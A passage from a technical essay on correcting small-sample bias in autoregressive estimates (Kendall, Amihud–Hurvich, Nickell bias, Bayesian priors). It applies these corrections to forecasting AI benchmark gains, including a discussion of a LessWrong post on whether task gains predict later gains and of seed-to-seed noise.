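5. For a 95% interval, generate new artificial series from the corrected equation, correct the estimate from each, and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

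If the estimate from ten pairs is 0.4, the bootstrap generates artificial series with a true persistence of 0.4. By Kendall's formula, their estimates should average about 0.18, a bias of −0.22, so the corrected value is about 0.62. Calculating Kendall's bias once gives the same answer because both methods calculate the bias at the estimate, which is itself too low.

The procedure's advantage is that it extends to several lags, a fitted trend or skewed innovations without new algebra. But it can only reuse residuals from the sample. The four pairs of OpenAI gains leave four residuals, which form 256 possible sequences when drawn with replacement, and none of these contains a breakthrough larger than those already observed.

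### Amihud and Hurvich's added regressor

When one variable predicts another, the slope's bias is φ times the bias in the predictor's estimated persistence, where φ measures how much of a surprise in the predictor shows up in the outcome at the same date. Amihud and Hurvich remove the bias by putting that surprise into the regression:

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta x_{t-1} + \varphi v_t + e_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the predictor's innovation and $e_t$ is the unrelated remainder. This makes the previous value $x_{t-1}$ strictly exogenous, so OLS estimates β without bias.

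Since $v_t$ is unobserved, the method replaces it with an estimate. The forecaster first estimates the predictor's persistence and corrects it with the two-step version of Kendall's formula. The residuals from the corrected equation then replace $v_t$ in the second regression, alongside $x_{t-1}$. Amihud and Hurvich prove that the remaining bias in β is exactly φ times the remaining bias in the corrected persistence, at any sample size. Any less biased estimator of persistence therefore also reduces the bias in the slope.

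They also prove that the second regression returns the ordinary slope plus $\hat\varphi$ times the correction to the persistence. In the earlier coding example, with ten pairs and a φ of 0.45, the true slope was 0.10 but the average estimate was about −0.07. The average estimated persistence was 0.53, so the two-step correction is about 0.34. This raises the average slope estimate by 0.45 × 0.34 = 0.15 to roughly 0.085, which has the correct sign.

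The standard error needs its own correction. Regression software treats the stand-in residuals as real data and ignores the uncertainty in the persistence behind them. Amihud and Hurvich use

$$SE_c(\hat\beta_c)=\sqrt{\hat\varphi^2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\rho_c)+SE(\hat\beta_c)^2}$$

where $SE(\hat\beta_c)$ is the figure from the software. Their annual data on stock returns and dividend yields for 1946 to 1990 show why this matters. The ordinary slope was 27.1, with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 3.05. The correction lowered the slope to 19.2. With the software's standard error, the t-statistic would have risen to 5.71, as if a smaller effect had become more certain. With the corrected one it fell to 2.10.

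The method leaves few degrees of freedom when the series is very short. The second regression estimates three coefficients, so five pairs leave only two. Amihud and Hurvich describe a cruder alternative from Lewellen, which assumes that the predictor's persistence is very close to 1 and uses the resulting bias as an upper bound. In the coding example, this bound is 0.45 × 4/10 = 0.18.

### When removing bias increases the error

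Mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Solving Kendall's formula removes most of the bias but multiplies the variance by the square of T/(T − 3). The table gives a rough comparison of root mean squared error, which is on the same scale as the estimate, for a true persistence of 0.5. It uses the formula for the bias and the large-sample variance, $(1-\rho^2)/T$.

| T | Without correction | Kendall's formula solved for ρ |
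|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Under these approximations, the correction reduces the error in long series only if the persistence exceeds about 0.41 or is strongly negative. The positive threshold rises to about 0.56 with ten pairs and 0.77 with five. These thresholds are probably too favourable to the correction, because the large-sample formula tends to understate the variance at high persistence. For example, in Amihud and Hurvich's simulation with 45 pairs and a persistence of 0.906, the standard deviation was 0.10, while the formula gives 0.06.

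When gains are unrelated, no approximation is needed. The earlier example with large and small gains extends to five gains, which form four pairs. Of the 16 sequences that start with a large gain, 14 have a slope. These slopes average −0.25, with a root mean squared error of 0.50 around the true value of zero. Solving Kendall's formula brings the average to exactly zero but raises the error to 1.74.

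Adding 1/T, here 0.25, to each slope also brings the average slope to zero and lowers the error to 0.44. It adds no variance because it shifts every estimate by the same amount. This correction works only if the true coefficient is zero, but that is often the hypothesis of interest. A forecaster who wants to check whether gains are unrelated can compare the ordinary slope with −1/T instead of correcting the slope.

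More information can reduce both bias and variance. Amihud and Hurvich simulated two correlated predictors over 200 periods and built into their method the fact that each depended only on its own past. In one setting, the standard deviation of the first slope estimate fell from 7.8 to 4.6 and its bias nearly vanished. When they left this information out, the variance no longer fell. Outside knowledge of this kind would probably help a forecaster with six models more than any of the formulas.

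### How the corrections perform in simulations

Amihud and Hurvich published the most detailed results for the added regressor, from simulations of 1,500 series in each of two settings matched to stock-market data. The table gives their results for the predictor's persistence and the slope, with root mean squared errors calculated from the biases and standard deviations.

| Quantity and its true value | Pairs | Bias, OLS | Bias, corrected | Error, OLS | Error, corrected |
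|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, 0.906 | 45 | −0.088 | −0.007 | 0.135 | 0.109 |
| Persistence, 0.990 | 379 | −0.012 | −0.001 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Slope, 19.24 | 45 | 8.45 | 0.61 | 14.3 | 12.1 |
| Slope, 2.08 | 379 | 1.07 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 1.29 |

The corrections remove about nine tenths or more of the bias here. They increase the variance slightly, but the total error falls in every row. However, they work best under the conditions tested here, with a persistence near 1 and at least 45 pairs. At 45 pairs, the software's standard error for the corrected slope averaged 5.5, while the true standard deviation was 12.1. The corrected standard error averaged 10.3, which is still 15% too small.

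The result is weaker when the predictor depends on its last two values. Amihud, Hurvich and Wang (2009) simulated 10,000 series per setting for this case in *Predictive Regression With Order-p Autoregressive Predictor*. With 50 observations and a true slope of zero on the most recent value, the OLS estimates averaged 5.3, and their correction reduced this average to 1.8. In some cases the correction still increased the total error, because the corrected estimates varied more.

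Their tests also provide some evidence on intervals. A two-sided test at the 5% level should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. For the same slope, the OLS test did so 9.5% of the time and the corrected test 7.7%, so the corresponding 95% intervals contained the true value in 90.5% and 92.3% of samples. The correction reduced false rejections more in one-sided tests that reject only in the direction of the bias, from 12.5% to 8.2%.

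Müller and colleagues compared four corrections: a bootstrap, two analytical formulas and their own simulation-based curve. They generated 1,000 series at each persistence from −0.99 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, at several series lengths. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the true persistence from the four corrected estimates. They ranked each correction by how much the predictions worsened when they shuffled that correction's estimates. Their own curve ranked first at every length except 15, and the bootstrap ranked last at every length.

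I don't think this ranking reveals much about which correction to use. A decision tree uses only the rank order of each input's values, so a badly biased estimate can be as informative as a well-corrected one if both put the samples in the same order. Müller and colleagues also warn that two similar estimators can make each other look less important. They cite work by Engsted in which analytical corrections outperformed the bootstrap for stationary systems of several variables, while the bootstrap did better for non-stationary ones. That result seems a more useful guide, though it concerns a different model.

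Psychologists have studied much shorter series, because their data often consist of a few sessions with one patient. In *Lag-one autocorrelation in short series*, Solanas, Manolov and Sierra (2010) compared ten estimators on series as short as five scores. One was the C-statistic, a modified sample autocorrelation that performs relatively well in short series with positive persistence. With five scores and a true persistence of 0.6, its bias was still −0.38, and a test based on it had at most a 9% chance of detecting the persistence, little better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

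Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, report these figures in a review of earlier simulations. In that review, most modifications of the sample autocorrelation again reduced its bias but increased its variability. For their own study, they simulated at least 2,000 series in each of 95 settings, with 10 to 100 scores per series and persistence from −0.9 to 0.9. They compared OLS and maximum likelihood with several other estimators, but did not test any of the five corrections above. With ten scores, they judged every method's performance poor in absolute terms.

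None of these studies reports interval coverage for any of the five corrections at the 5 to 15 observations typical of AI series. The smallest sample reported for Amihud and Hurvich's method is 45 pairs, and the simulations with five or six scores concern other estimators. Before using one of the corrections on so few models, a forecaster should simulate it at the actual series length and over a plausible range of persistence, and record the total error as well as the bias.

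### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians reject bias correction altogether, because a Bayesian with a flat prior leaves the OLS estimate unchanged. Jarociński and Marcet trace this position to Sims and Uhlig (1991) and list its assumptions: a flat prior on the constant, the persistence and the logarithm of the innovations' standard deviation, squared-error loss, and a first observation taken as given.

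The last assumption matters most. Jarociński and Marcet think that the contrast between Bayesians and frequentists is misleading, because the two sides usually treat the first observation differently. In frequentist simulations, the first value is typically a random draw from the series' long-run distribution, so it tends to lie near the mean. The Bayesian who takes it as given has in effect assumed that it could lie at any distance from the mean, with no distance more likely than another. Once both sides share an assumption, they agree:

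| Assumption about the first observation | Frequentist | Bayesian with a flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| A draw from the long-run distribution | Adjusts upwards | Adjusts upwards |
| Unrelated to the mean and persistence | Does not adjust | Does not adjust |

They showed this by simulating 100,000 series of 100 pairs at each persistence from 0.7 to 1.2, in steps of 0.01. When the first value came from the long-run distribution and the OLS estimate was 0.95, the Bayesian best guess was about 0.97. When they made the spread of first values 100 times as wide, the frequentist bias almost disappeared, because the way a series returns from a distant start shows how persistent it is.

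The Bayesian adjustment assumes that the series starts from its long-run distribution, which is roughly like adding a data point in which the first value is followed by itself. This point lies on the line where the next value equals the previous one. That line has a slope of 1, so the extra point usually tilts the fitted line towards that slope. In a simulated series of 100 values, the adjustment raised the estimated slope from 0.93 to 0.96.

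An extra point has far more influence on four pairs than on a hundred. The first OpenAI gain was −0.16. Adding a pair in which −0.16 follows −0.16, with the weight that Jarociński and Marcet's formula implies at the original estimate, raises the slope from −0.43 to about −0.26. This only approximates the full posterior, but Kendall's formula lowered the slope to −0.73, so the agreement that Jarociński and Marcet found near a persistence of 1 doesn't hold here.

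The assumption is at least plausible for gains, since the first one observed could have been typical, but not for scores. Taken literally, the autoregression fitted to the six OpenAI scores implies a long-run mean of 178 ECI points and a standard deviation of about 5. The series starts with GPT-5 at 150, more than five standard deviations below that mean. This is too low to be a plausible random draw from the long-run distribution, so the usual case for adjusting the 0.93 upwards fails, whichever school the forecaster belongs to.

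A frequentist can reply that forecasters seldom rely on a single series. Averaging estimates for twenty developers does not remove the bias, so a forecaster who does this has reason to care how the method behaves across samples. A frequentist can also question the flat prior. Jarociński and Marcet leave open whether it is truly uninformative and use it only to describe the likelihood.

A frequentist correction is designed so that, for any value of ρ, its error averages zero over all the series that value could produce. The Bayesian estimate instead minimises the expected squared error given the one observed series, averaged over the values of ρ that the prior allows. It can be biased at every value of ρ and still have a smaller squared error overall.

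A pilot study by Krone and colleagues shows how much the choice of prior can change the estimate. They simulated 1,000 series of ten scores at each of three values of ρ and compared two priors that rule out values outside the range −1 to 1. One prior is flat between these limits, while the other, a reference prior designed for autoregressions, gives more weight to values near them. The table shows the average estimates, with standard deviations in brackets.

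| True ρ | Flat prior between −1 and 1 | Reference prior |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.33 (0.29) | −0.37 (0.34) |
| 0 | 0.05 (0.29) | 0.08 (0.36) |
| 0.5 | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.46 (0.28) |

At a persistence of 0.5, the flat prior leaves a bias of −0.12, but its root mean squared error is only 0.28. By the rough formulas above, OLS on the same nine pairs would have an error of about 0.40, and solving Kendall's formula would raise it to 0.43. The reference prior has less bias at both 0.5 and −0.5, but its root mean squared error is no smaller than the flat prior's at any of the three persistence values. Krone and colleagues chose priors for the mean and the innovations that were close to the values used to simulate the data, which makes both priors look more accurate than they would without that knowledge. An AI forecaster would have to get that knowledge from another source, such as other developers'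 series.

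## Do gains on one model predict gains on the next?

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, the 2022 post on the forum LessWrong that Gwern criticised, tests whether the tasks that improved most from one model to the next also improved most at the following step. It found correlations close to zero in three families of language models, and concluded that a task's recent improvement has "exactly zero predictive power" for its next one. That may be true of gains, but task scores could still be predictable, because the correlation between gains can also be zero when scores carry over fully from model to model.

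### Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM

The first scores came from Gopher, a family of DeepMind models that differ in their number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). For each task, the author compared the gain from a small Gopher model to the 7-billion-parameter one with the gain from there to the largest, which has 280 billion. The two gains were uncorrelated across tasks on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. Gains within Gopher also did not predict the gains from Gopher to Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model. For Google's PaLM, with models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the earlier gain explained 4% of the variance in the later one on BIG-bench (R² = 0.04). Results on another 30 language tasks were similar.

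A reader pointed out one exception: the correlation was negative among the smallest Gopher models, when the 7-billion-parameter model was the one to predict. The author suggested that scale may not help models this small, in which case the differences between their scores would be noise. Noise would make the correlation negative because a model that scores high by chance raises the gain over the previous model and lowers the gain to the next.

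The author had expected easy tasks to improve quickly at every step and hard ones slowly, which would produce a positive correlation, whereas noise would produce a negative one. The two effects could cancel, but the author thought this was unlikely to happen every time. The author compared task scores to a stock index that rises over the years through unpredictable steps.

In the comments, several readers suspected that percentages understate progress near 0% and 100%, so the author converted the Gopher scores to logits (the logarithm of the odds of a right answer), which stretch both ends of the scale. The correlation was still zero. The author also simulated 60 tasks, varying the size of real differences between tasks relative to noise. Heavy noise made the correlation negative, and a correlation of exactly zero was unusual.

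However, "close to zero" is imprecise. An R² of 0.04 means a correlation of about 0.2, if it is positive, as one commenter assumed. If the PaLM comparison covered about 60 tasks, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.06 to 0.43. With 30 tasks, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.19, so a modest relationship could easily be missed.

### What a slope of zero means

Suppose that each task has its own long-run level, and that scores follow a first-order autoregression around it:

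$$y_{i,t} = a_i + \rho\, y_{i,t-1} + e_{i,t}$$

$i$ is the task, $t$ is the model, and $a_i$ is the task effect. All scores may also rise together from one model to the next, but this doesn't affect the argument, because the regression compares tasks with one another and its constant absorbs the average gain.

Three models give each task two gains, $g_1 = y_1 - y_0$ and $g_2 = y_2 - y_1$. Let $\gamma$ be the variance of a task's scores around its level. Scores one model apart then have a covariance of $\rho\gamma$, and scores two models apart have a covariance of $\rho^2\gamma$. It follows that

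$$\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2) = -\gamma(1-\rho)^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(g_1) = 2\gamma(1-\rho)$$

and the slope of the second gain on the first is

$$-\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

The slope is −0.5 when nothing carries over from one model to the next (ρ = 0) and approaches 0 as ρ approaches 1. It is never positive, even at ρ = 0.9, when a good score on a task lasts for many models. The slope does not depend on the number of tasks, so scoring 60,000 tasks instead of 60 would estimate it more precisely but would not make it an estimate of ρ.

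Many people would make that mistake unknowingly, because the standard method for estimating ρ reduces to the same regression. Regressing each score on the previous one, with a separate constant for every task, is equivalent to first subtracting each task's averages. With two usable pairs per task, this turns each variable into minus half a gain in the first pair and plus half a gain in the second. *Dynamic Linear Panel Data*, an exercise sheet for a microeconometrics course, works through this algebra and shows that with many units (here, tasks) the estimate has a bias of $-(1+\rho)/2$. Adding that bias to ρ gives $-(1-\rho)/2$, the slope above.

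Economists call this error Nickell bias. Nerlove had found it in simulations, and *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects* (Nickell, 1981) derived exact expressions for it when the number of units is large and the number of periods is fixed. The course page *IV and Dynamic Panel Data Models* gives an example in which a true persistence of 0.5 is estimated as −0.25.

Under this model, the forecaster can correct the bias by doubling the slope and adding 1, so a slope of zero implies a persistence of 1. A task that scores 10 points above the average task on one model should still score about 10 points above it on the next, apart from new surprises. The best forecast for each task is its current score plus the average gain. As with a stock index, the forecaster can't tell which tasks will beat that average, but can still predict where most scores will be.

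Carry-over can't fully explain the Gopher scores on MMLU. One commenter tried to predict the largest model's accuracy on each task from the next largest model's accuracy, which explained only 7% of the variance. Adding two smaller models raised this to 8%. The commenter then noticed that the smaller models scored near chance on these four-option questions, so their scores held almost no information about the tasks and there was little to carry over.

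Longer series reduce Nickell's bias slowly. The next table applies his general formula, as given in Mućk's *Dynamic panel data models*, to a large number of tasks.

| Usable pairs per task, T | Bias at ρ = 0 | Bias at ρ = 0.5 | Bias at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.95 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.54 | −0.71 |
| 5 | −0.20 | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.16 | −0.24 |

When the true persistence is 0.5, the OLS estimate from a single series of ten pairs has a bias of about −0.25. Pooling many tasks reduces the bias to −0.16. With many tasks, the numerator and denominator of the OLS error are close to their averages, so the only remaining bias comes from estimating a mean for every task. Other estimators avoid this remaining bias but are somewhat less precise.

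### Noise in the shared score

The autoregression leaves out the reason the post's author expected a positive correlation, which is that some tasks may be easier to improve at every step. Suppose instead that the true gain on task $i$ is the average gain $m_t$ plus a fixed amount $s_i$, which has variance $S$ across tasks. Each score also contains run noise $v_{i,t}$ with variance $V$, which does not carry over. The two observed gains are

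$$g_1 = m_1 + s_i + v_{i,1} - v_{i,0}, \qquad g_2 = m_2 + s_i + v_{i,2} - v_{i,1}$$

Both contain $v_{i,1}$, the noise in the middle model's score, with opposite signs. The slope of the second gain on the first is therefore

$$\frac{S-V}{S+2V}$$

For gains that share no model, such as the first and third gains in a series of four models, the noise terms are all different and the slope is

$$\frac{S}{S+2V}$$

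I derived these two formulas myself, but the noise part has a published parallel in research on schools, described below. They give the following slopes:

| S divided by V | Slope for adjacent gains | Slope for gains that share no model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The author's 60-task simulation measured the adjacent slope. The argument that an exact cancellation is too much of a coincidence is weaker for this slope, because the cancellation doesn't have to be exact. Any ratio of S to V between 0.4 and 2 puts the slope within 0.25 of zero, and with 60 tasks a correlation must be about 0.25 to be statistically significant. Ratios across this fivefold range would therefore usually look like "no correlation".

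Regression to the mean appears here even if no one selected the tasks for their large first gains, contrary to a commenter's objection. Both gains in the formula contain the middle score, so any luck in that score pushes them in opposite directions on every task.

Unequal step sizes also affect the correlation. If one step multiplies the differences between tasks by $k_1$ and the next by $k_2$, the covariance becomes $k_1 k_2 S - V$. With $S = V = 10$, two small steps ($k_1 = k_2 = 0.3$) give a correlation of −0.44, similar to the smallest Gopher models. A small step followed by a large one ($k_1 = 0.3$, $k_2 = 3$) gives −0.02, similar to the main Gopher comparison. The same $S$ and $V$ can therefore produce both results, and no fine balance is needed, because a first gain that is mostly noise hardly correlates with anything.

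Chinchilla is harder to explain this way. The predictor was Gopher's gain from 7 billion to 280 billion parameters, which was probably large compared with the noise. With multipliers of 3 and 1, the same values give a correlation of 0.35, but the author found no correlation. So the tasks on which Gopher improved most with size were apparently not the ones on which Chinchilla's different training helped most. In the model's terms, the tasks did differ in true gain, but those differences did not persist from one step to the next.

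### A fourth model separates the explanations

A fuller model has room for both accounts. Let $P$ be the variance of lasting surprises, improvements on particular tasks that happen once and then stay. The variance of an observed gain is then $G = S + P + 2V$, and the two slopes are

$$b_{\text{adjacent}} = \frac{S-V}{G}, \qquad b_{\text{separate}} = \frac{S}{G}$$

The two slopes determine all three shares of the variance in gains (again my own derivation). Persistent differences between tasks account for $b_{\text{separate}}$. Noise in each of the two scores that make up a gain accounts for $b_{\text{separate}} - b_{\text{adjacent}}$, and lasting surprises account for the rest, $1 + 2b_{\text{adjacent}} - 3b_{\text{separate}}$.

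| Explanation | Adjacent gains | Gains that share no model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores carry over fully, with lasting surprises | 0 | 0 |
| Persistent task differences equal to run noise (S = V) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Scores return halfway to the task's level (ρ = 0.5) | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Nothing but run noise | −0.50 | 0 |

With three models, we can calculate only the middle column, where the first two explanations look identical. Adding a fourth model lets us distinguish them, but the test needs many tasks. If the true correlation is one third, a test with 60 tasks would give a significant result about three-quarters of the time, and one with 30 tasks would do so less than half the time.

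Gopher's MMLU results cover four model sizes, but they can't distinguish between the two explanations. The two smallest models score near chance, so the gain between them is mostly noise, and both explanations predict a correlation of about zero. A useful test needs four models that all score clearly above chance and below the ceiling.

Education researchers have long faced the same problem, because American states reward schools for improving their test scores. Kane and Staiger (2002) note in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* that successive changes in scores should have a correlation of −0.5 if scores are pure noise and 0 if changes are permanent. They found a correlation of −0.37 for fourth-grade mathematics in North Carolina. Dividing this by −0.5, they concluded that temporary factors made up 74% of the variance in yearly changes. For a measure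 that follows the same pupils from one grade to the next, the correlation was −0.45 and the temporary share was 90%.

Their calculation assumes that no school improves persistently faster than others, so that $S$ is zero. *Stability of School Building Accountability Scores and Gains* (Linn and Haug, 2002) tests this assumption with four years of fourth-grade reading scores from Colorado. It compares schools' gains from year 1 to year 2 with their gains from year 3 to year 4, which have no test in common, and finds a correlation near zero. If North Carolina's schools behaved the same way, about a quarter of the variance in their yearly changes was lasting surprises and the rest was noise, and hardly any schools improved persistently faster than others.

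Kane and Staiger found that averaging partly helps. Using a weighted average of several years of past scores, instead of a single year, more than doubled the R² of their forecasts of school performance. One of the LessWrong commenters similarly suggested looking for a clearer signal across several model versions. If the predictor is the average gain per step over two steps, the slope becomes $(S - V/2)/(S + V/2)$. With $S = V$, this is 0.33 instead of 0, even though the predictor still shares a model with the gain it predicts.

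### How much scores change when training is repeated

The size of $V$ determines whether noise could plausibly cancel real differences between tasks. Retraining a model with a new random seed, the number that sets its starting values and usually the order of its data, shows how much its score varies by chance. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) calls this variation seed variance and measures it on 7-billion-parameter models, so that researchers can check whether a new dataset beats the old one by more than chance would explain.

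Task-by-task results are rare, but *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) includes a small set. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that had completed 90% of its training and ran the last 10% three times, each time on different data. MMLU scores were 36.1, 36.2 and 36.3, while scores on CSQA, a test of common sense, ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Across the ten tasks, the variance between runs averages 0.25 squared points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Full retraining would probably produce more variation, because these three runs shared the first 90% of their training.

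*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports full reruns of a 3-billion-parameter model. Three seeds gave average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tasks. Scores on BLiMP, a separate grammar test, varied by 1.6 points between the same runs, and the estimated effect of the training method under study changed sign on that test, from −0.3 to +0.9.

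Studies with more runs disagree somewhat about how much results vary between seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compares ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was mostly highly consistent, but a few of the 50 runs were outliers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports strong variation in benchmark accuracy over eight seeds of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when only the starting values differed, though scores on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, were relatively stable. The findings differ partly because the studies measure different things, since models can learn at the same pace and still differ on a particular benchmark.

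Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a narrower dataset, can be much noisier. Over five seeds, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found standard deviations in accuracy of 4.3 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, and 3.6 points on COPA, a test of cause and effect (reported as variances of 18.2 and 12.8). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that repeated fine-tuning runs varied by roughly twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test, which was ±3.4 points. If both figures are 95% margins, the standard deviation between runs was about 3.5 points.

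Image classifiers need so little compute that researchers can retrain them many times. Huang (2026, *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*) trained three architectures on three datasets, 50 times each. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*) varied one source of randomness at a time over 200 seeds in five case studies. Resampling the data caused the most variance, usually more than twice as much as the starting values. The total variation was about as large as the individual improvements researchers were publishing.

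| What the researchers repeated | Runs | Standard deviation in points | V in squared points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last tenth of language-model training, typical task | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Full training of image classifiers | 50 per setting | 0.13 to 0.69 | 0.02 to 0.48 |
| Fine-tuning, RTE | 5 | 4.3 | 18.2 |
| Fine-tuning, COPA | 5 | 3.6 | 12.8 |

None of these experiments involved a frontier model. They also don't show what would happen if the developer changed the data or the training method, as it does between releases.

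### Repeated tests of one trained model

The same model can also get a different score on a repeat of the same test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 5 to 15 points. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so one extra right answer adds more than 3 points.

Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, also vary because a small early difference can lead two attempts to take different steps from then on. Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two settings, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The reported score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026).

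Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested six pairings of agent and model on one task, improving the code that trains a flight-delay classifier. They ran each pairing 52 times and scored the resulting classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Switching to a larger model added 0.0091 on average, but when one run of each model was compared, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time. Gains measured from single runs on this task would therefore be mostly noise.

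Noise from testing adds to $V$ just as noise from training does, but it is much easier to reduce. Averaging 20 independent tests cuts a testing variance of 25 squared points to 1.25. However, a forecaster can't learn how the model would have scored after another training run by adding more tests.

### Luck with the questions

Task scores also depend on which questions the test happens to contain. If a model can answer half of all possible questions correctly, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of 5 percentage points. MMLU tasks range from around 100 questions to 1,534, and at the larger size the standard error is 1.3 points.

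Only part of this variance adds noise to the gains, because every model answers the same questions. An unusually easy set raises all the scores, and this shared increase cancels when the forecaster subtracts one score from another. Suppose that two models' right and wrong answers have a correlation of $r$ across questions. Of the 25 squared points of variance on a 100-question test, $25r$ cancels and $25(1-r)$ remains in $V$. At $r = 0.5$, this leaves 12.5 squared points, or a standard deviation of 3.5 points per score. Adding this to the variance measured by retraining would count some of it twice, because each new run partly changes which questions a model happens to get right.

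For tasks of that size, $V$ is 12.5, so the adjacent slope is zero only if $S$ is also 12.5. The tasks' persistent gains would then have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is plausible for a modest step between models. Observed gains would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, the square root of 3 × 12.5. If their standard deviation is actually 15 points, their variance is 225, and $S$ and $2V$ account for only 37.5 of it. Lasting surprises would have to account for the other 83%, and carry-over would be a much better description.

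A forecaster can use an outside estimate of $V$ even with only three models. I expect noise to explain the zero slope on small tests and between similar models, but it is probably too small to explain it on large tests and after big jumps in scale.

### Many tasks, but few sets of models

Gwern's objection that the post had one observation rather than 62 concerns shocks that affect a whole model. The simplest such shock does no harm to this regression. If a failed training run lowers the score on every task by 5 points, the constant absorbs the loss and the slope does not change.

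The objection is much stronger when a shock affects some tasks more than others. Suppose half the tasks are mathematics, and $S$ and $V$ are both 9 squared points, so the slope should be zero. If only the middle model has unusually good mathematics data, which raises its mathematics scores by 3 points relative to the average task and lowers its other scores by 3, the slope becomes −0.25. If instead the first model is 3 points weak in mathematics, the middle one is average and the last is 3 points strong, the slope is +0.25. Using a million tasks would change neither figure, because the whole difference comes from the training data chosen for each of the three models.

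The post's five near-zero results are less independent than they look, because they come from three sets of models from two companies. Gopher's BIG-bench and MMLU comparisons use the same three models, and PaLM's two comparisons both use another three. The Chinchilla comparison shares two models with the Gopher comparisons.

Gwern also mentioned random seeds as a source of noise, but the partial reruns of the 1.6-billion-parameter model are somewhat reassuring. If each task has 0.5 points of noise, independent of the other tasks, the average of ten tasks should vary by about 0.16 points between runs, and the reported figure is 0.1. Randomness late in training therefore seems to affect tasks separately, at least in those three runs. Shocks that affect many tasks together are more likely to come from deliberate changes in data or method, which reruns hold fixed.

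### S-shaped progress on single tasks

Several commenters proposed an explanation that doesn't involve noise. On many tasks, performance stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises quickly and levels off. One commenter sorted tasks by whether each of the three models is near chance ("floundering"), improving ("learning") or on the plateau. Of the ten possible sequences, two should give a slightly negative correlation between successive gains, four no correlation and four a positive one. If most tasks go from floundering to plateau within a single step, only one of the positive sequences remains, and the commenter expected an overall correlation near zero.

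This count treats each sequence separately, whereas the regression mixes them. A task that makes its entire jump in the first step cannot improve in the second, so sudden jumps alone produce a negative correlation. Suppose one task jumps in the first step, another jumps in the second, and four do not move. The slope is −0.2. If we add two tasks that improve gradually, by half a jump at each step, the slope across all eight tasks is zero, although nothing in the example is random. Another commenter came to a similar view after starting to work out the S-curve explanation in detail. They lost confidence in it because most simple versions give a positive or a negative correlation, depending on the parameters.

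S-curves can therefore explain a slope of zero, but only if sudden and gradual tasks balance, much as the noise explanation requires $S$ and $V$ to balance. A fourth model would help distinguish the two explanations because it would add a third gain, which has no score in common with the first. Noise in the shared score makes the slope between the first and third gains higher than the slope between adjacent gains. With S-curves, gains further apart are usually less alike, because a task that was improving at the first step has often reached its plateau by the third.

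The author replied that taking logits should straighten the S-curves and reveal the correlation, but that no correlation appeared. Logits straighten an S-curve only if it runs from 0% to 100%, and MMLU curves start at 25% because a model can guess among four options. To allow for this, the author subtracted 14 points, the lowest score of any model on any task, before taking logits, and again found no correlation.

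That adjustment removes only part of the floor. Suppose the share of questions a model can answer without guessing rises from 1.8% to 11.9% to 50%, two equal steps in logits. If it guesses on the rest, it scores 26.3%, 33.9% and 62.5%. After the subtraction, the logits rise by 0.57 and then by 1.33, so steady progress appears to more than double in speed. A commenter who rescaled PaLM's scores on the 30 language tasks to a narrower range before taking logits gained some predictive power, but still found it "confusingly low".

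### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published the same regression for newer models, but later work is relevant to parts of the dispute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares model generations problem by problem on six benchmarks. Later generations solved more problems on all six, and on four of them the problems that newer models were the first to solve tended to be harder. This is consistent with each problem having a threshold of difficulty, which models cross roughly in order from easiest to hardest. If so, scores would jump suddenly on a task whose problems are about equally hard and rise gradually on one whose problems vary widely in difficulty.

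Other studies predict scores from a fitted curve rather than from the last gain. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve to earlier generations to estimate the limit on scores at a given amount of training compute. They then checked how often later models stayed within that limit. On four benchmarks, the error in that frequency was below 2%. In mathematics, however, the limit kept rising over time.

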